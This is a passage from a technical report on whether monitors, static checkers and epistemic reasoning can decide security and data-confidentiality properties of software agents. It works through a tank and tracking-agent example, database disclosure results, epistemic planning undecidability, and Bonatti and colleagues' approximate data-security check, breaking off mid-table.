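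A data security violation occurs at one particular answer in *a*'s history, as Schneider's conditions require, but a monitor that observes only *a* cannot recognise that answer. Schneider notes that monitors meant to prevent information flow enforce a stricter requirement. As a result, they also block some harmless runs.

Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider showed in *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (2006) that static analysis can enforce exactly the decidable requirements, such as that a program halts within 100 steps. Monitors can also enforce some undecidable requirements, such as that a program never writes to the first 512 cells of its storage, which stand for the part of a disk that a computer reads when it starts. No static analysis can decide this for every program, but a monitor can block the write just before it happens.

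Every requirement that a monitor can enforce has confirmable violations, but some requirements with confirmable violations cannot be enforced. Hamlen and colleagues corrected earlier work that had treated the two classes as the same. A monitor may be unable to act in time. Suppose a program signals that it has finished with a resource, and the requirement is that such signals are always true. If the program uses the resource again, the monitor can detect this, but another program may already have received the resource. The intervention may also be a violation itself, as when a monitor that can only stop programs has to enforce a rule that programs never stop. A deadline measured in seconds causes similar trouble, because time keeps passing after the monitor stops the tank's agent.

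Rewriting a program before it runs can enforce some requirements that monitors cannot. Hamlen and colleagues give the example of a file whose existence untrusted programs must not discover. A rewriter can change each program so that directory listings omit the file. This works without determining which programs would have reacted to the file, because those programs can no longer do so and the rest behave as before.

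The tank's developer could likewise prevent the code that answers the tracking agent from reading the stored location. The tank data would still not be secure, because the tracking agent could infer the location from the fuel level.

### Real computers are finite

Unlike a Turing machine, which has unlimited tape, a real tank's computer has a fixed amount of memory. With m bits of memory, an agent that receives no new input has at most 2^m configurations. If it runs for that many steps without doing anything forbidden, it has repeated a configuration and will repeat the same permitted steps forever. Safety is therefore decidable for such agents. However, even one kilobyte of memory allows 2^8192 configurations, a number with more than 2,400 digits, so nobody can run the agent long enough to complete this check.

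Perhaps a cleverer checker could get the answer quickly by reading the code. Pérez-Acle's time-budget theorem rules this out for a checker that has to be right about every program. Fix a budget of T steps and ask whether a program performs a forbidden action within that budget. Running the program for T steps always settles the question. Now take any other checker that is supposed to be always right, and write a program d that works as follows:

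1. Run the checker on d itself, with the budget T.
2. If the verdict is "permitted", perform the forbidden action.
3. If the verdict is "forbidden", stop without performing it.

If the checker finishes early enough for d to act within the budget of T steps, any verdict it gives on d is wrong. A checker that is always right must therefore take so long on d that the budget runs out before d can act. On a computer that can simulate another program with at most a constant-factor slowdown, the checker's running time on d is at least T/c for some constant c, once T is large enough. The program d is short because it consists of a fixed part and the number T, and a budget of a billion steps takes only about 30 bits to write down. The checker's running time can therefore grow exponentially with the length of the program it checks.

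The same argument applies to agents with m bits of memory. A checker that is always correct needs on the order of 2^m steps in the worst case, and at least almost m bits of memory of its own. In the worst case, a perfect check before deployment is therefore not much faster than running the program in a sandbox, an isolated environment where its actions do no harm. A checker that is faster on every program must abstain or make mistakes on some.

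Checking an agent that receives requests takes more computation, because this calculation covers only a program with a fixed input. To check that a program halts within 100 steps, Hamlen and colleagues' method has to try every input the program could read in that time. Even with only two input symbols, that is 2^100 inputs, or about 10^30.

Pérez-Acle also ran the construction against eight checkers, with budgets from 8 to 1,024 steps. One checker ran each program for the full budget and was right every time. The other seven, including one that ran the program for half the budget, one that searched the code for the forbidden instruction and one that flipped a coin, were each wrong at every budget about the program written against them. Randomness does not remove the original undecidability either. If a checker that flips coins were right with a probability of at least two thirds on every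 program, an ordinary algorithm could decide an undecidable problem by calculating the probabilities of the checker's two verdicts more and more precisely until one exceeded a half.

### How common are the hard cases?

Worst cases may be rare, so Pérez-Acle measured how often simple tests fail on programs that nobody designed to defeat them. The sample was 2.2 million random programs, 200,000 at each of eleven lengths from 4 to 24 instructions. They ran on a simulated machine whose instructions can copy and compare numbers, add or subtract one, jump, publish a value or perform the forbidden action. The safety test ran each program for a fixed number of steps and passed it if nothing forbidden had happened. Pérez-Acle compared the results with verdicts based on firmer evidence, such as that the program had halted, had repeated a configuration or contained no forbidden instruction.

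Only 1.6 per cent of the programs were unsafe, and short tests caught most of them. Among unsafe programs with 24 instructions, an 8-step test wrongly passed 30.2 per cent, a 16-step test 2.9 per cent and a 32-step test 0.2 per cent. Across the whole collection, a 64-step test missed two unsafe programs, and tests of 128 steps or more missed none.

The confidentiality test compared what a program had published for each of the two values of the secret. Longer tests eliminated the missed leaks here too, but beyond 64 steps they did not reduce the false alarms. From that point on, the test wrongly rejected between 0.03 and 0.37 per cent of the compliant programs, depending on their length. At 4,096 steps, it rejected 5,434 of them. Each of these programs published the same endless sequence for both values of the secret, but at different speeds, so one run was ahead of the other whenever the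 test stopped.

These error rates leave out the programs that none of the methods could settle, because nobody can count errors without knowing the right answers. The omitted programs are likely to include the hardest ones. Random strings of instructions also differ from the code that people or AI systems write. Still, the results suggest that the obstacle arises mainly with programs designed to defeat a checker, which is also Pérez-Acle's reading.

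Writing a program that outlasts a test takes little skill. A program that counts down from d before performing the forbidden action reaches that action at step 2d + 3, so anyone who knows the length of the test can choose a large enough d. Programs written without hostile intent can also be hard to check. Pérez-Acle tested one that looks for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and performs the forbidden action if it finds one. This program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true. It passed every test of up to a million steps, but only a proof of the conjecture could show that it is safe. A similar program, based on the false claim that every square is below one million, failed at step 1,001.

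How much the theorems matter in practice therefore depends on who writes the agent. The tank's developer wants the check to succeed and can rewrite any part of the program that the checker cannot handle. A gatekeeper who examines code from a stranger or an untrusted AI system has to expect programs chosen because they are hard to check.

### What a developer can still prove

A developer can still prove that a particular agent is secure, as with the version of the tank above whose simulated machine moves back and forth between two cells forever. Schneider points out that a program proved to satisfy a requirement needs no run-time monitor for it. In proof-carrying code, the developer supplies such a proof with the program, and the user's computer checks the proof before running the program. Checking a given proof always finishes, although searching for one may not. Hamlen and colleagues therefore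 note that some requirements undecidable for programs alone become decidable for programs accompanied by proofs.

A developer can also use a condition that is sufficient for security but not necessary. Bonatti and colleagues propose replacing the agent's possible histories, which no algorithm can determine in general, with a larger set that is easier to describe. If every history in the larger set is secure, so is the agent. However, this check can reject secure agents. In their example, an agent only ever sends empty answers, but the check rejects it because the larger set includes a history in which it sends a secret.

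Pérez-Acle's admission theorem describes when a checker with false alarms is good enough. Let P be the set of permitted programs, and let O be those that the gatekeeper is obliged to admit. The gatekeeper can do its job if it admits exactly the programs in some set A such that

O ⊆ A ⊆ P

A gatekeeper that always reaches a verdict exists if and only if some decidable set A includes every program the gatekeeper must admit (the set O) and only safe programs (the set P). If the gatekeeper may keep some programs waiting forever, A only has to be confirmable. When O contains every safe program, A must equal P, and neither kind of gatekeeper exists. But the task is easy if the gatekeeper only has to admit programs of a simple, recognisable form, such as those that load a number and return it. The Linux kernel uses a checker of this type for small extension programs. It admits those it can prove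 safe and rejects the rest, including some that are harmless.

How many acceptable programs a checker fails to certify depends on the checker and on the programs. Pérez-Acle tested sound methods on all 483,641 programs of up to four instructions in one small language. The methods certified 98.2 per cent for safety without a mistake, but for confidentiality they certified only 42.6 per cent of the programs whose status was clear. Cruder rules reject a larger share of safe programs as programs grow. Pérez-Acle also examined every possible machine with three to five states in a simplified model. A rule that admits only machines in which the forbidden action appears nowhere accepted 71.9 per cent of the safe machines with three states, but only 47.3 per cent of those with five.

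When a static check rejects too much, the developer can use a dynamic check instead. For data security, the dynamic check has to calculate what the tracking agent could infer from each answer. Whether this calculation always finishes depends on how the tracking agent reasons.

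## Does reasoning about what others know add undecidability of its own?

In the proofs so far, the undecidability came from the agent's own program, which simulated a Turing machine while the recipient inferred nothing. But checking the tank for data security can be undecidable even if anyone can predict everything the tank will do, because the check also has to determine what the recipient will infer.

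### A tank that sends one fact

The following construction is this report's own, though it uses only standard logic. The tank sends the tracking agent one fact p, "fuel is low", and then stops. The secret s is "the tank is at the support centre". The tracking agent stores nothing at the start. It reasons in first-order logic, the standard logic of "and", "or", "not", "for all" and "there is", and it has one rule:

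(p ∧ ψ) → s

In words, if fuel is low and ψ is true, then the tank is at the support centre. Here ψ is any first-order sentence that mentions neither p nor s. Such a sentence is valid if it is true however one interprets its terms. The tank leaks the secret exactly if ψ is valid:

- If ψ is valid, the tracking agent can prove it without any information about the world. When p arrives, both conditions of the rule hold, and s follows.
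- If ψ is not valid, some interpretation makes it false. Since ψ mentions neither p nor s, we can extend this interpretation by making p true and s false. The rule still holds, because one of its conditions is false. So s does not follow from p and the rule.

Before p arrives, s does not follow even if ψ is valid, because p might be false. The set of violated secrets therefore grows from empty to {s} if ψ is valid, and stays empty otherwise.

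The sentence "if one depot supplies every unit, then every unit has a depot that supplies it" is valid, so a tank facing a tracking agent with this sentence as ψ leaks its location. The converse, "if every unit has a depot that supplies it, then one depot supplies every unit", is not valid, because different depots might supply different units. With the converse as ψ, the same tank is secure. These two cases are easy to decide, but Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide validity for every first-order sentence. An algorithm that decided data security for every recipient of this kind would also decide validity for every first-order sentence, so no such algorithm exists.

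The construction uses infinitely many recipients, one for each ψ, but a single recipient is enough if the tank has infinitely many possible answers. Suppose the tracking agent has a numbered list of all programs. When it receives a number n, it runs program n and concludes s if the program halts. To decide whether sending n is safe, the tank would have to decide whether program n halts. So a dynamic check can be undecidable too, even though the tank knows exactly what it is about to send and how the recipient reasons.

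In both examples, one can confirm a leak, by searching through all proofs of ψ or running program n, but one cannot confirm security. A dynamic check that runs out of time must therefore either block an answer that may be harmless or let it through and risk a leak.

The problem becomes decidable if the tracking agent's search has a limit, as any real agent's does. If it gives up after a million steps, the tank can find out what it infers by running the same million steps. But the developer has to know the limit, because a tracking agent that searches slightly longer may find a proof that the tank's search missed. Pucella concludes that further progress in security research based on logics of knowledge will require a better understanding of what agents with limited resources know.

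### What visible tables reveal about hidden ones

Describing what a recipient knows rarely requires full first-order logic. Database researchers have studied simpler kinds of background knowledge and worked out which ones keep the leak problem decidable.

Benedikt, Bourhis and colleagues (2019), in *Reasoning about Disclosure in Data Integration in the Presence of Source Constraints*, give the example of a hospital that wants to hide which patients received treatment in which specialty. It publishes the opening hours of each building, the times when each patient can receive visitors, and a list of doctors with their specialties and buildings. No published table connects a patient with a specialty. But suppose it is common knowledge that every patient in a building has a doctor there, and that patients receive treatment in their doctor's specialty. An attacker can then reason as follows:

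1. The patient's visiting hours match the opening hours of only one building, so the patient is in that building.
2. The patient therefore has a doctor there.
3. All the doctors in that building are cancer specialists.
4. So the patient received treatment for cancer.

An earlier paper, *Inference from Visible Information and Background Knowledge* (Benedikt, Bourhis and colleagues, 2015), studies the general problem. The recipient can see the complete contents of a database's visible tables but not its hidden tables, and also knows some background rules. The visible tables leak a secret if the secret is true in every database that obeys the rules and has exactly these visible contents. The hidden tables can have any number of rows, so there are infinitely many such databases, and no algorithm can check them all one by one.

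What the recipient can infer depends on whether it sees the complete contents. Suppose the tracking agent sees a list of tanks that are taking on supplies and a list of open supply points, and knows that each of these tanks is at an open supply point. If only one supply point is listed, the agent can infer where the tanks are, unless the list might be incomplete.

There are two questions about leakage. The first is whether the visible tables in a *given database* leak the secret with their current contents, which is roughly what a dynamic check has to find out. The second is whether the tables would leak it in *some possible database*, meaning with at least one choice of contents. A developer faces the second question before deployment, when the data do not yet exist.

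The answers depend on the form of the rules. Benedikt and colleagues mostly consider if-then rules whose then-part may assert that something exists, such as "if a tank is taking on supplies, there is a supply point where it is". Without further restrictions, both versions are undecidable. A rule is *frontier-guarded* if a single fact in its if-part mentions everything the two parts share. The supply rule is frontier-guarded, but the rule "if x is parked beside y and y is parked beside z, then x and z belong to the same convoy" is not, because no fact in its if-part mentions both x and z.

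| Background rules | Leak on a given database | Leak on some possible database |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier-guarded, without "or" or names of particular things | Decidable | Decidable |
| Frontier-guarded, with names of particular things | Decidable | Undecidable |
| Frontier-guarded, with "or" in the then-part | Decidable | Undecidable |
| Any if-then rules | Undecidable | Undecidable |

For a given database, Benedikt and colleagues construct a formula that is true of exactly those databases that obey the rules, have the same visible contents as the given one and make the secret false. The visible tables leak the secret if and only if the formula is true of no database. When the rules are frontier-guarded, the formula belongs to the guarded negation fragment of first-order logic, and an algorithm can decide whether a formula in this fragment is true of any database. The algorithm works because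 any formula in the fragment that is true of some database is also true of one with a tree-like structure, and automata can search for those.

In the worst case, the algorithm's running time is doubly exponential in the size of the input. No algorithm can do fundamentally better, even if every rule only requires the entries in one column to appear in another. Even when the rules and the secret are fixed, the running time can grow exponentially with the size of the visible tables.

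A recipient may also be able to infer that something is false. Benedikt and colleagues describe a clinic that publishes its patients' names but not their appointments. Nobody can infer from the list that Smith has an appointment with Dr Jones, but if Smith is not on it, anybody can infer that there is no such appointment. Under Bonatti and colleagues' definitions, a developer who also wants to prevent this must add the negative fact to the list of secrets. For very simple rules, negative leaks are much easier to check, in time polynomial in the size of the database.

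### One database that stands for all the others

The question about all possible databases is decidable for the simplest rules in the table, because it is enough to test one database, in which every visible table has a single row and every entry is the same value, c. Benedikt and colleagues prove that if any database leaks the secret, this "critical" one does too. An inference that works on another database still works when every visible value is replaced by c, because the rules name no particular things and contain no "or". The proof assumes that the secret does not name a particular thing either.

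In the hospital, c is then the only patient, building, time, doctor and specialty in the published tables:

1. Patient c can receive visitors at time c, so the patient is in a building that is open then. The only open building is c.
2. The patient therefore has a doctor in building c and received treatment in a specialty of that doctor.
3. The only doctor on the list for building c is c, with specialty c. So patient c received treatment in specialty c.

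The secret can be deduced, so the hospital's publication rules can cause a leak. But on a day when every building has the same opening hours and doctors from several specialties, the published tables may reveal nothing. A static check would still have to reject the rules, while a dynamic check, run each morning, could approve that day's tables.

When the rules can contain "or", the critical database is no longer enough and the problem becomes undecidable. The proof uses a tiling problem, which is to decide whether a finite set of tile types can cover an infinite grid, given restrictions on which types may lie side by side or one above the other. No algorithm can decide this for every set of tiles. Benedikt and colleagues let the visible tables describe an attempted tiling and the hidden tables contain a challenge to it, such as a pair of neighbouring tiles that supposedly do not fit. The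 secret is true exactly when the challenge fails. If the tiling is correct, every challenge fails, so the recipient can infer the secret without seeing the hidden tables. Some database therefore leaks the secret if and only if a tiling exists.

Names cause trouble only because different names denote different things. The 2019 paper by Benedikt and colleagues notes that its methods still work if two names might denote the same thing. That is little help in the tank example, because the support centre and the front line are certainly different places.

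### Knowledge about knowledge

A secret can also be about what someone knows. The command centre might want to warn the tank of an ambush without the tracking agent learning that the tank knows about it. Logicians measure such statements by their modal depth, which is how many uses of "knows" are nested inside one another. "Fuel is low" has depth 0, "*b* knows that fuel is low" has depth 1, and "*a* knows that *b* knows that fuel is low" has depth 2.

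The usual way to represent such knowledge is a Kripke model. It consists of a set of possible worlds, the facts true in each one and, for each agent and world, the worlds that the agent considers possible there. An agent knows something if it is true in all the worlds the agent considers possible.

Burigana, Felli and colleagues (2023) illustrate this in *A Semantic Approach to Decidability in Epistemic Planning (Extended Version)* with two generals who can defeat an enemy only by attacking together. General A has decided to attack at dawn, but General B does not know this. The model has two worlds, "attack" and "no attack", and only A can tell them apart. A sends a messenger across the valley, where the enemy may capture him.

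An event model describes what such an action does to everyone's knowledge. It lists the events that might happen, each event's precondition and any facts it changes, and which events each agent cannot tell apart. Here the events are "the messenger arrives", which can happen only if A has decided to attack, and "the enemy captures him", which can always happen. Only B can tell these two events apart.

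To update the model, pair each world with each event whose precondition is true there. An agent considers one pair possible from another if it considered both the world and the event possible. This gives three new worlds:

- A will attack, and the messenger arrives.
- A will attack, and the enemy captures the messenger.
- A will not attack, and the enemy captures the messenger.

Suppose the messenger arrives. B now knows about the attack, but A does not know that B knows, because A considers it possible that the enemy captured the messenger. If B sends the messenger back and he arrives again, the updated model has four worlds. A then knows that B knows, but B does not know that A knows this. Every successful crossing adds another world and another level of knowledge. Two simple actions can therefore produce models of any size, and a model that can grow without limit can store a computation.

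### How nested knowledge can hold a computation

Epistemic planning is the search for a sequence of actions that gives agents particular knowledge, or keeps it from them. The plan existence problem is to decide whether any finite sequence of actions from a given finite set achieves a given goal, starting from a given Kripke model.

A card puzzle in Pucella's survey shows what such a plan can look like. From a pack of seven cards, Alice and Betty draw three each and Eve gets the last one. Alice and Betty want to learn each other's cards by public announcements without Eve learning any of them. Say Alice has 1, 2 and 3, Betty has 4, 5 and 6, and Eve has 7. Alice announces that her hand is one of

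123, 145, 167, 246, 257, 347, 356

Betty holds a card from every hand on this list except 123, so she knows that Alice has 123. Eve can rule out only the three hands that contain her own card. Each of the other six cards appears in two of the remaining four hands, so Eve cannot tell who holds any of them. Betty then announces that Eve has 7, which lets Alice work out Betty's hand but tells Eve nothing new.

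In general, no algorithm can decide whether such a plan exists. Earlier proofs needed actions that have preconditions of depth 2, or that have preconditions of depth 1 and can change facts. The problem is decidable if preconditions and changes depend only on facts, not on anyone's knowledge. That left open the case of preconditions of depth 1 and no changes of fact. Achilleos (2026) proved in *An Undecidability Proof for the Plan Existence Problem* that this case is also undecidable.

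The proof is a reduction from Post's correspondence problem, an undecidable problem about strings. The problem starts with a finite set of blocks, each with one string of 0s and 1s on top and another below. The task is to decide whether some sequence of blocks, possibly with repetitions, gives the same string along the top as along the bottom. For example, if block A has 1 above 11 and block B has 10 above 0, the sequence AB works because it gives 110 along both the top and the bottom.

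Achilleos stores the two strings in a Kripke model. Two chains of worlds lead away from a starting world, one for the top string and one for the bottom string, and each further world in a chain carries a 0 or a 1. At the end of each chain there is a stock of spare worlds. The actions work as follows:

1. *Add a block.* There is one such action for each block. It extends the two chains by the block's top and bottom strings. It does not have to change any facts, because an update makes a separate copy of a world for each event that can take place there. One spare world with a 1 can therefore supply as many 1s as the block needs.
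2. *Close.* This action removes the spare worlds, after which it is impossible to add more blocks.
3. *Remove 0* and *remove 1.* Each of these deletes the last symbol from both chains if it is the right one. If either chain ends in a different symbol or is already empty, the action leaves a mark of failure in the model.

The goal is to add at least one block and empty both chains without a mark of failure. For the blocks above, this plan succeeds: add A, add B, close, remove 0, remove 1, remove 1. A plan exists if and only if the blocks have a matching sequence, so no algorithm can decide whether a plan exists.

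Preconditions of depth 1 are enough because each event's precondition only concerns neighbouring worlds. For example, a precondition can identify the end of a chain after closing by requiring that no world one step further on carries a symbol. The marks of failure are permanent because no action changes any facts. Once an agent knows a plain fact in such a system, no later action can remove that knowledge.

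Achilleos first gives the proof for a single agent that may have false beliefs, including about what it believes, and concedes that this case is probably not very realistic. A version for two agents uses the standard concept of knowledge, under which agents know only truths and know what they do and don't know. Each chain then alternates between worlds that agent 1 considers possible and worlds that agent 2 considers possible. A symbol far along the chain is part of what agent 1 thinks agent 2 might think agent 1 might think, and so on to greater depths. This nested uncertainty serves the same purpose as the tape in a Turing machine.

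### Restrictions that make planning decidable

Achilleos concludes that modal depth may be the wrong measure of how hard these problems are. Other restrictions work better, mostly because they keep the models from growing:

- If no two events in an action have preconditions that can be true together, each world pairs with at most one event, so the number of worlds cannot increase.
- If there is a limit on the length of the plan, one can try every sequence of actions up to that length.
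- If there is only one agent, no action changes facts, and the agent knows what it does not know, there is no need for two worlds with the same facts. Every action then amounts to deleting worlds, so a plan never needs more steps than there were worlds at the start.

The one-agent case is NP-complete, which means that a proposed plan is easy to check, but finding one can be as hard as solving any problem whose solutions are easy to check.

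Burigana and colleagues require that if *i* knows that *j* knows something, then *j* also knows that *i* knows it. The models then have a maximum size, which makes plan existence decidable for any number of agents. The generals do not meet this requirement, because after the first message B knows that A knows about the attack, but A does not know that B knows. Burigana and colleagues recommend their condition for cooperative groups whose members act and communicate in view of one another. It would be a risky assumption about a tracking agent that can talk to the command centre in private. Under a weaker condition, which applies the rule only to longer chains of alternating knowledge (*i* knows that *j* knows that *i* knows, and so on), the problem remains decidable for two agents but not for three or more.

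*Depth-Bounded Epistemic Planning* (2024) instead limits the planner, giving an algorithm for a planning agent that reasons about others' knowledge only to a fixed depth. A recipient that reasons more deeply than the planner could still draw conclusions the planner missed.

### Recipients that remember everything

Reasoning about what agents know can make verification undecidable even if the whole system is finite. A model checker determines whether every possible run of a system meets a requirement. This problem is decidable if the system has finitely many states and the requirement concerns only what the system does. It may be undecidable if the requirement concerns what the agents know and the agents have perfect recall, meaning that they remember everything they have observed. An agent's record of past observations can grow forever, even in a finite system.

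Engelhardt, Gammie and van der Meyden, in *Model Checking Knowledge and Linear Time*, consider perfect recall the most appropriate assumption for security. A recipient can easily keep a log, so a guarantee that relies on its forgetting something is weak. They also summarise results that Ron van der Meyden and Nikolay Shilov published in 1999. The difficulty comes from common knowledge, which means that everyone in a group knows something, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. With two or more agents, checking requirements that combine common knowledge with "until" is undecidable. One such requirement is "the plan is not common knowledge between the tank and the command centre until both have left the base".

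Without common knowledge, the problem is decidable, but the memory required grows very quickly with the modal depth of the requirement. For a system of size m, van der Meyden and Shilov's method needs roughly m units of memory at depth 0, 2^m at depth 1 and 2^(2^m) at depth 2, with a further exponential for each additional level. If m is 10, the figure for depth 2 has 309 digits. With more than one agent, no method can avoid this kind of growth.

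Engelhardt and colleagues found several cases in which the memory grows only polynomially, even with common knowledge:

- There is only one agent whose knowledge matters.
- Agents communicate only by broadcasting to everybody.
- Agents rely only on what they observe now, with or without a clock.

The one-agent case is useful for data security because the requirement that *b* never learns the tank's location concerns only what *b* knows. The checker can therefore treat the other agents as part of *b*'s environment.

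In *Model checking an Epistemic μ-calculus with Synchronous and Perfect Recall Semantics*, Bozianu, Dima and Enea (2013) later found a decidable part of a more expressive logic by excluding every form of common knowledge. The logic in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge of Strategies* (2025) covers what agents know about one another's strategies. Model checking for this logic is decidable without common knowledge, but whether it is decidable with common knowledge is an open question.

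Adding probability makes verification harder. *Undecidable Cases of Model Checking Probabilistic Temporal-Epistemic Logic* (van der Meyden and Patra, 2015) showed that restricted versions of the problem are decidable when requirements cover a limited number of future steps but undecidable when they cover an unlimited future. In the case of the probabilistic leaks discussed earlier, a developer might want to prove that the tracking agent never becomes more than 50 per cent sure of the tank's location. There may be an algorithm that checks this for the next hundred steps but none that checks it for the whole future.

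A developer might write the requirements first and have a program check whether any system could meet them. *Revisiting satisfiability and model-checking for CTLK with synchrony and perfect recall* (2008) reports that this problem is undecidable for one standard logic of time and knowledge with perfect recall, even without common knowledge. It can therefore be possible to check a finished design against its requirements even when the question of whether any system could meet them is undecidable.

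### From finding a leak to proving that there is none

Security researchers study how to prevent the kind of knowledge that planning researchers study how to bring about. A plan with the goal "*b* knows the tank's location" is a way to leak the location to *b*, and proving that no such plan exists proves that *b* cannot learn the location through the available actions. Whether the location is secure against these actions is therefore the negation of whether a plan exists, so if one question is undecidable, both are.

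A search through longer and longer sequences of actions eventually finds any plan that exists, because each model along the way is finite and the planner can always check whether the goal holds in it. No procedure can confirm in every case that no plan exists, just as none can confirm in every case that a program runs forever. A planner is therefore useful for finding leaks, but its failure to find one proves security only up to the length of the plans it has tried.

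Achilleos's goal is more complicated than an ordinary secret because it concerns what one agent knows about the other's uncertainty. A small addition that is not in the paper turns the goal into an ordinary secret. The addition is a third agent *b*, who sees every action but does not know the tank's location, and a new action that lets the tank send *b* the location only once Achilleos's goal holds. Then *b* can learn the location if and only if the blocks have a matching sequence. The new action needs a precondition of depth 2, so this argument does not show whether ordinary secrets are undecidable when all preconditions have depth 1.

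Plan existence also differs from data security in that a planner may choose the actions of every agent, including the tank. If no plan leads to the forbidden knowledge, the tank is safe whatever anyone does. But if there is a plan, it may depend on an answer that the tank's program would never send, or the command centre may reveal the location instead of the tank. To show that the tank violates data security, a plan has to use only actions that the agents' programs allow and end with an answer from the tank that gives *b* a secret it could not infer before.

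The developer can avoid some of this difficulty by making the tank's rules depend only on plain facts, as in "report the fuel level only if the tank is at the base", rather than on nested knowledge, as in "report the fuel level only if the command centre knows that the tracking agent knows the route". If the conditions and effects of all the agents' actions involve only plain facts, plan existence is decidable, even when the goal concerns what the agents know about one another.

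## How can an agent protect a secret when its beliefs about the recipient are incomplete?

Even if the tracking agent's reasoning is simple enough for an algorithm to reproduce, the tank cannot check exactly whether its own answers preserve data security, because it does not know everything the tracking agent stores and may know only some of its inference rules. Bonatti and colleagues therefore give the tank an approximate, incomplete model of the tracking agent. They set out to prove that the tank can still guarantee data security if all the model's errors are on the safe side.

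### The worst-case rule

A wrong model can cause a leak in two ways. The tank may assume that the tracking agent already knows the location when it does not, or it may overlook an inference that its answer makes possible. The worst-case rule guards against both:

1. Underestimate the secrets that the recipient could infer before the answer.
2. Overestimate the secrets that it can infer because of the answer.
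3. Send the answer only if every secret in the overestimate is also in the underestimate.

If both estimates err in the right direction, every answer that passes satisfies

secrets inferred because of the answer ⊆ overestimate ⊆ underestimate ⊆ secrets inferred before

So the recipient could already infer every secret that the answer lets it infer.

Suppose the tracking agent asks about fuel, and the tank is not sure whether the command centre has already revealed the tank's location. The underestimate leaves the location out, because the command centre may not have revealed it. The overestimate includes the location, because the tracking agent may connect low fuel with the support centre. The tank therefore refuses to answer. If the command centre had already revealed the location, the tank has only withheld an answer that would have been harmless.

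### What the tank has to model

The approximation consists of a description of the recipient's history, a description of its state, a list of secrets and two consequence relations, one that infers too little (UCn) and one that infers too much (OCn).

The description of the history can be partial, so the tank can use its own record of the messages between the two agents. This record fits every history compatible with the tank's, whatever else the tracking agent did.

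The tank also has to guess which facts the tracking agent can store. It may use the name "status" for a fact that the tracking agent calls "repair needed", and it may not know that the tracking agent can calculate distances. A correspondence relation links each fact in the tank's approximate language to the real facts it may stand for, of which there may be one, several or none.

The description of the state uses *conditions*. A condition is a set of facts that the recipient might store together. Sets are necessary because an old fact and a new one may reveal a secret that neither reveals alone, as with the tank's region and its fuel level. There are three collections of conditions:

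- Nec contains conditions that the recipient certainly stores.
- Poss contains those that it may store.
- New contains those that it may store now but did not fully store before the last event.

Suppose the tank has just reported low fuel to a tracking agent and knows nothing else about that agent. If the tracking agent believes such reports, Nec contains the condition {fuel is low}. Poss contains every combination of facts, and New contains every combination that includes "fuel is low".

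Each part has its own correctness condition, except for the language, which matters through the others.

| Part | Correct if | Example of a leak if it is not |
|---|---|---|
| History | It fits every history the recipient may have had, given its messages with the agent | The model excludes the possibility that the tracking agent knows the tank's region, and a fuel report completes the inference |
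| Secrets | Every secret has a counterpart, and every fact that may stand for a secret counts as one | The tracking agent infers the location as a map reference, which the tank's list does not cover |
| Nec | The recipient stores every condition in it, in every history that fits | The tank sends its location to an agent that it wrongly thinks has it already |
| Poss | It contains every condition the recipient may store | A condition missing here is also missing from New |
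| New | It contains every condition that the last event may have completed | A fuel report leads the tracking agent to look up the tank's position, and the model omits this |
| UCn | The recipient can draw every inference in it, whatever else it stores | The tank sends its location because it wrongly thinks that the tracking agent could already calculate it |
| OCn | It covers every set of facts that causes a secret | The model omits the step from low fuel to the support centre |

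A developer in doubt should therefore make Nec and UCn smaller and everything else larger. This can be very restrictive. For example, if one fact in the tank's language may stand for either its current position or an old one, the tank has to treat both as secret.

### Which facts cause a conclusion?

The word "causes" in the last row has a technical meaning. Suppose the list of the tank's soldiers is also secret and the tracking agent may already have it. After a fuel report, New contains the condition {fuel is low, the soldiers list}, because the fuel level is new. The list follows from this condition, so a crude overestimate would treat the fuel report as revealing the list.

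To avoid this, Bonatti and colleagues say that a set of facts causes a conclusion if the recipient would draw the conclusion from those facts whatever else it stored, and no smaller part of the set would be enough. The soldiers list follows from itself, so the fuel level isn't needed and the two facts together do not cause it. If the tracking agent needs both the region and the fuel level to work out the location, then that pair causes the location. The overestimate only has to link secrets to the sets that cause them.

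### The two formulas and the theorem

Let h be the tank's history and h·e the same history after an answer e. The tank derives Nec and New from its history, and AppSec is its approximate list of secrets. The two estimates are

UViol(h) = ⋃ {UCn(C) : C ∈ Nec(h)} ∩ AppSec

OViol(h·e) = ⋃ {OCn(C) : C ∈ New(h·e)} ∩ AppSec

The first collects the secrets that follow from conditions the recipient certainly stored before the answer. The second collects those that may follow from conditions the answer may have completed. Poss appears in neither formula. The tank's history is approximately data secure if every answer e in it passes the check

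OViol(h·e) ⊆ UViol(h)

Theorem 6.1 of *Secure Agents* states that if the approximation is correct, every approximately data-secure history is data secure. The proof shows that the check detects every leak. If an answer e violates data security, the tracking agent has some possible history g, compatible with the tank's history, after which it can infer a secret s only with e.

1. Since the tracking agent can infer s after the answer, some set C of its stored facts causes s.
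2. At least one fact in C is new. Otherwise the tracking agent could have inferred s before.
3. OCn is correct, so the tank's model contains counterparts C′ of C and s′ of s such that s′ is in OCn(C′).
4. The history and New are correct, so C′ is in New(h·e). The list of secrets is correct, so s′ is in AppSec. Hence s′ is in OViol(h·e).
5. Now suppose s′ were also in UViol(h). Then it would follow, under UCn, from some condition in Nec(h). Because Nec and UCn are correct, the tracking agent would really have stored matching facts before the answer and could have inferred every fact that s′ may stand for, including s. But it could not infer s.
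6. So s′ is in OViol(h·e) but not in UViol(h), and the answer fails the check.

### A gap in the proof

Step 1 assumes that some set of stored facts causes the secret. This is true if new facts never remove conclusions and each conclusion depends on finitely many facts. But the general conditions on Cn also allow agents that withdraw conclusions, and the theorem can fail for such agents. The following counterexample is not in the paper.

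The tracking agent starts with an empty state and communicates only with the tank. It infers from low fuel that the tank is at the support centre, unless it has been told that the centre is closed. Low fuel does not cause this conclusion in the technical sense, because the tracking agent would not draw it in every state that includes low fuel. Only the location itself causes it. A model in which OCn adds no inferences therefore counts as correct. With that model, OViol is empty, so the fuel report passes the check and the tracking agent infers the location.

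A developer can close this particular gap by including the step from low fuel to the location in OCn, even though that step has an exception. News that the centre has reopened needs its own entry, because it could lead an agent that already knew about the fuel to the same conclusion. The proof works unchanged for recipients that never withdraw conclusions and whose conclusions each depend on finitely many facts.

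### The soldiers list

Bonatti and colleagues illustrate the check with a tank that protects both its current location and its list of soldiers. In its model, UCn adds nothing to what the tracking agent stores, and OCn adds only the step from low fuel to the location. Combining their scenarios gives four cases:

| What the tracking agent certainly has | Proposed answer | UViol before | OViol after | Verdict |
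|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Fuel is low | Empty | The location | Refuse |
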